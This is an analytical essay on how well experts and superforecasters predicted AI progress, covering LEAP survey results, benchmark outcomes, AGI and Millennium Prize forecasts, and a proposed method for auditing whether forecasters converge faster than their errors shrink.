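For FrontierMath, the panel's disagreement was about as large as its error. The median expert forecast 75% for 2030, and 23% of experts gave central forecasts of 90% or more. If the central forecasts followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have been about 20 points. The score has already reached 94% and cannot exceed 100%, so the final error will be between 19 and 25 points, and the ratio of error to disagreement will be between about 0.9 and 1.2. This is only one question, and scores with an upper limit don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but the spread would have given readers a fair idea of how wrong the median might be.

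The range of expert forecasts also included the right answer. Nearly a quarter of the experts expected FrontierMath to be almost solved by 2030, and it was almost solved by 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected 33% by 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

In the tournament's climate forecasts, the gap between the two groups' medians was a weaker sign of error. The medians for the price of hydrogen were $1 apart, but both were at least $3 too low. For carbon capture, the medians were 0.28 million tonnes apart, but they were too high by 0.31 and 0.59 million tonnes. The gap between medians is a cruder measure of disagreement than the spread of individual answers, which was probably wider.

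Each of these comparisons describes disagreement at a single time, so they can't show whether disagreement among AI forecasters shrinks faster than their errors. LEAP has begun to repeat questions, which should eventually help. In spring 2026 it again asked how large an impact AI would have by 2040, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations, but the accuracy of those forecasts can't be checked until 2040.

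### A Millennium Prize problem

The largest error concerned mathematical research. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

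LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, only a year before the solution. AI that substantially helped people solve a problem also counted. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a yes by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. If the question resolves as yes, the first group will have Brier scores below 0.04 and the second above 0.49.

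The 60% forecast can look more accurate than it was because the event happened early in the period it covered. If the median expert had thought the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply about a 6% chance in the first year and a median date of around 2037. On the same assumption, the researchers' median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. The medians would be 17 years apart, but both would be too late, by about 11 and 28 years. The 6% and 4% figures are probably too high, because someone who expected AI to improve steadily would have put even less probability on the first year or two.

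One event can't show whether either group was miscalibrated. The researchers' survey is even harder to test, because a median date doesn't show how much probability they put on the next two years. An individual forecast can be more informative. Todd, for example, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, and explains the low figure partly by expecting AI to be better at answering hard questions with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, than at finding new ideas.

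## Testing AI forecasts whose dates have not arrived

Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so nobody can measure their errors yet. But researchers can already check whether AI experts are converging, because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the outcome. If the experts aren't converging, the question of whether they converge faster than their errors shrink doesn't arise.

### How much AI experts disagree

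For each question that asked for quartiles, Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, then pooled the distributions. Across the first three surveys, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance of the pooled distributions, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%.

Economists are similarly divided when the outcome is still some way off. In the US survey figures for 1969 to 1981, disagreement made up roughly 57% of the combined variance for GNP and 40% for the price level 4½ quarters before the target year ended. Three quarters later, its share was below 20% for both.

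The split depends on the shape of the fitted distributions, because three points give little information about an expert's tails. But the raw answers show a similar split. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the middle half of experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median expert's quartiles were 9% and 28%, so a typical expert's range was about as wide as the range across experts.

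On that question, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, and experts' own uncertainty made up 65% and 53% of the variance. Disagreement between experts made up the rest, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for 2025 and 15 for 2030. The central forecast was also much lower for 2025, at about 4% compared with 18%, so disagreement relative to the central forecast was about the same for both dates. The apparent strong convergence at short horizons therefore depends on measuring disagreement in percentage points.

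The experts' fields do not explain their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The four groups' forecasts look alike because each group contains a wide range of views.

### What changed between the first and eighth surveys

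LEAP has asked one question twice, in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. Panelists gave probabilities for where AI's impact would fall by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

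The gap between the two groups' means fell from 0.36 to 0.17, but this doesn't show whether individuals came to agree. For example, four panelists who answer 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a mean of 8, and it stays at 8 whether they all move to 8 or the outer two move to 6 and 10.

The change in spread depends on who moved in which direction:

new variance = old variance + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of first answers and changes

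If the changes were roughly normally distributed, the published shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The standard deviation of the first answers was not published, so the table uses an assumed value of 1.

| Correlation between first answer and change | Standard deviation of second answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 |
| −0.45 | 1.00 |
| −0.8 | 0.61 |

So the published changes are compatible with more disagreement, the same amount or much less. A negative correlation alone would not prove convergence either. If people's answers vary randomly between surveys, those who first gave unusually high answers will tend to give lower ones later, even though the overall spread stays the same.

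Comparing the standard deviation of the matched panelists' expected levels between surveys would show whether they came to agree, and comparing the average width of their individual distributions would show whether they became more certain.

The matched experts may have converged somewhat on the level that each considered most likely, since the share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. But answers can spread out even as more people choose the same one. For example, if six people's answers change from 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 to 6, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 10, the share choosing level 8 doubles while the standard deviation rises from 0.9 to 1.3.

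If the experts did converge, news about AI or exposure to the same arguments is a much more likely cause than 2040 getting closer, since nine months is only about 5% of the time that remained.

### A team that did converge

One small group of forecasters has clearly moved towards a common date. In August 2026, the *AI 2027* team wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its expected dates had barely changed and that it felt "somewhat more confident". At the time, its most bullish member gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The team counts a system as one if a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

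Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every forecaster on the team now expected this to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

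The team members had a good reason to change their minds together, but their agreement now depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3x to 3x. If it were 1.3x, AI would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2, and all the forecasters would probably have moved too far in the same direction.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these extend measures of the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent methods would be.

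### Scoring an AGI forecast early

The same LEAP survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists.

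The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's quartiles for the date were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying the quartile probabilities by 80%, to allow for AGI arriving later or never, gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| Evaluation date (end of year) | Probability of AGI by then |
|---|---|
| 2026 | about 1% |
| 2027 | about 2% |
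| 2030 | about 7% |
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |

The first three rows assume that the 20% is spread evenly between May 2026 and the end of 2039, but the published quartiles would fit any probability from 0 to 20% for the end of 2030. The table also combines medians from separate answers, so it may not match any one expert's view.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, an evaluator would treat its arrival date as right-censored and score only the probabilities up to then. On the threshold-weighted score that Taggart and colleagues recommend, where 0 is perfect, the expert forecast would get about 0.0003 years, and a forecast that AGI would never arrive would get exactly 0.

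The LEAP forecast is more useful when compared with a very different one. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would need more ability than LEAP's AGI, although LEAP's definition adds the cost limit and the vote. Suppose a forecaster takes the middle of that range, 50%, as the chance of LEAP's AGI by the end of 2027. If it arrives by then, the forecaster will have given that outcome about 21 times the probability implied by the LEAP median. If it doesn't, the LEAP median will have implied about twice the forecaster's probability for that outcome.

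One year of results could therefore provide strong evidence that the LEAP experts' forecasts were too slow, but only weak evidence that the fast forecaster was wrong. Either way, most of the experts' distribution would remain untested.

Organisers could make such forecasts easier to test by asking for an early date as well as a median. LEAP did this for a question about when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. An evaluator can score the 5% forecast in 2028 without assuming a shape for the distribution.

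### Four AI results or one

Even several AI forecasts with known outcomes may provide only one test. The Forecasting Research Institute lists four results that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If these are the probabilities that AI would do at least as well as it did, and the four results were independent, the chance of all four is the product, about 3 in 100,000.

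If the results depended completely on one another, the chance of all four happening could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. The stated probabilities are the same in both cases, but the chance of all four happening differs by a factor of more than 700.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose the forecasters thought there was a 10% chance of very fast AI progress, and that the four results would be independent once the speed of progress was known. The probabilities in the last two columns are invented, but they average out to the stated ones.

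| Result | Stated probability | If progress is very fast | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 75% | 2.0% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 60% | 1.3% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 90% | 12.3% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 20% | 0.3% |

The chance of all four results is then about 0.8%, which is 260 times the chance if they were independent. This still suggests that the superforecasters' probabilities were too low. The tournament's experts gave 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%. Under those probabilities, the chance of all four results is 0.2% if they were independent and up to 8.6% if they were not. Whether the results suggest that the experts' probabilities were also too low could depend entirely on how closely the results were linked.

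The same problem affects larger sets of questions. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions give an average about as precise as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the result is about 3.1. Adding more questions of the same kind could never raise it above 3.3.

Suppose the 40 questions have 50% intervals, and 12 of the intervals contain the outcome. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get 12 or fewer hits only 0.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between hits, the standard deviation of the hit rate is about 28 percentage points, so a rate of 30% is within one standard deviation of the expected 50%.

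Benchmark results are likely to be correlated, because a new model can raise the best scores in mathematics, programming and computer use in the same week, and the same investment pays for progress in all three. Todd reviewed some informal predictions from March 2025 and judged that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. A forecaster who always underestimates AI could have this record, but so could a calibrated forecaster who faced one unexpected acceleration. More benchmarks from the same period can't distinguish these two forecasters, but results from later periods could, because a calibrated forecaster should sometimes overestimate progress.

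### When the question changes

Changes in measurement can look like forecast errors. When LEAP asked about AI use at work, it told panelists that AI's share of work hours was 2%. The source later revised its estimate for November 2024 to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%, so the forecast looks too low. But if the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the share grew by a factor of about 1.4 from the revised midpoint, while the forecasters had expected it to double, so they overestimated its growth.

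Benchmarks change too. The programming test LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its problems, and LEAP's question counts the best score on any set. Suppose a model can solve 20% of such problems and is tested on four sets of 15. Its scores will average 20%, but its best score will average about 31%. The recorded outcome can therefore rise without any improvement in the model.

Percentage points are a poor measure of error near the top of a scale. Experts who forecast 90% when the score is 95% miss by 5 points, but they expected twice as many unsolved problems as there were. Experts who forecast 50% when the score is 55% miss by the same amount, but they expected only 11% too many. Disagreement and error must both shrink in points as a score approaches 100%, so the ratio between them may reflect that limit more than the experts' forecasting. Evaluators can reduce this effect by also comparing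 forecasts and scores as odds, which have no upper limit.

Definitions of general AI leave even more room for interpretation. Besides the 90th-percentile definition, the Institute's post on the eighth survey has a footnote that describes AGI as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI could meet the first definition years before the second. The outcome of the vote also depends on who is on the panel and how its members interpret the definition at the time.

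Forecasts of a vote can also be ambiguous. LEAP asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert's answer was 23%. The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* called this a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the corrected version describes it as a share of panelists. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Someone testing calibration needs to know which the expert meant.

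The Millennium Prize question had a similar problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and 20% by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues found that optimistic experts tended to interpret "substantially assist" broadly and pessimistic ones narrowly. Many pessimists pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If the question required an award, a proof published in September 2026 could not count until late 2028. Clearer wording would probably have made the experts agree more, even if none had changed their views about AI.

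Early grading can expose such ambiguities. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten qualitative forecasts five months before their deadline. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author at first thought the forecast had clearly failed, but found the result more ambiguous on closer inspection.

The timing of a question can also affect how accurate forecasters appear. If organisers add a question because a benchmark score has just jumped, part of that jump may be luck. Suppose ten benchmarks each gain 10 points a year on average, with random variation of 8 points (one standard deviation). The one that gains most in a given year will gain about 22 points on average, but only 10 the next year. Forecasters who extend its latest gain will be too optimistic by about 12 points on average. If a question instead appears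 when a trend is already well established, even poor forecasters can do well by following it.

### How to audit convergence

An audit has to start before the outcomes are known. LEAP could audit its 2025 forecasts about the end of 2027 by asking the same questions again one year and three months before that date. It is planned to run for three years, which is long enough.

1. **Fix the questions, horizons and evaluation dates.** Organisers publish the wording, data source and benchmark version before anyone forecasts. If a benchmark changes, they keep the old version running or declare the question unscorable under a rule written in advance.
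2. **Follow the same people.** LEAP lost 23% of its expert responses between its first two surveys. The main analysis should use people who answered at every horizon, with a second analysis that includes everyone. The evaluator should also check how weighting affects the spread. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Correcting for this barely changed the overall forecasts, but that doesn't show what it does to disagreement.
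3. **Ask for distributions.** Quartiles are enough to test 50% intervals. For events without a fixed date, forecasters should also give the probability of the event by each evaluation date.
4. **Keep every question in the record.** Questions that resolve early stay in the analysis alongside those still open, and the evaluator scores both only up to the evaluation date.
5. **Calculate disagreement, consensus error, their ratio and interval coverage at each horizon.** The same questions must appear at all horizons. Otherwise, easier questions at the shorter horizons could produce a false improvement.
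6. **Compare the experts with an extrapolation fixed in advance.** In May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 3 hours and 6 minutes. One LEAP expert suggested that time horizons grow 4- to 10-fold a year, and Murphy and colleagues considered the true rate likely to be in that range. At those rates, the horizon would reach eight hours between October 2026 and January 2027. The median expert expected 2030, and the median superforecaster 2028.
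7. **Group related outcomes.** Mathematics benchmarks might form one group and company revenues another. With five independent groups, even five errors in the same direction would happen by chance 6% of the time, so the audit needs at least six groups to detect a bias at the 5% level in a single year.
8. **Report bounds for disputed questions.** The evaluator calculates coverage once with all of them as hits and once with all as misses.

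### What overconfident convergence would look like

Two invented panels show which results would count against the experts. The panels have the same disagreement and the same consensus error, both measured in points, but their members state different amounts of uncertainty. Coverage is for 50% intervals and assumes normally distributed errors.

| Months before the date | Disagreement | Consensus error | Ratio | Panel A: stated standard deviation | Panel A: coverage | Panel B: stated standard deviation | Panel B: coverage |
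|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 15 | 1.3 | 19 | 50% | 19 | 50% |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 2.0 | 8 | 31% | 13 | 49% |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 3 | 16% | 10 | 49% |

In both panels, disagreement shrinks much faster than error. Panel A's members become overconfident as they converge, while Panel B's members know that their agreement does not make the outcome more predictable, and their intervals remain calibrated. The audit would therefore show overconfident convergence if the ratio rose and coverage also fell well below 50%. The evidence that agreement caused the overconfidence would be stronger if the people who moved furthest towards the consensus also narrowed their intervals most, without a matching gain in accuracy.

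The evaluator can test coverage by choosing one question from each group in advance. With eight independent groups, a calibrated panel would have at most one hit only 3.5% of the time, so that result would be evidence of overconfidence. The test would detect Panel A's fault 63% of the time at three months, but only 23% of the time at 12 months. Repeating the audit for three years would provide 24 questions and, if the years were independent, raise those figures to 97% and 51%.

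Disputed questions could still make the test inconclusive. With 24 questions, seven or fewer hits would indicate overconfidence. If 21 questions have clear answers and five of those are hits, the final total could be anywhere from five to eight, so the result depends on how the other three resolve.
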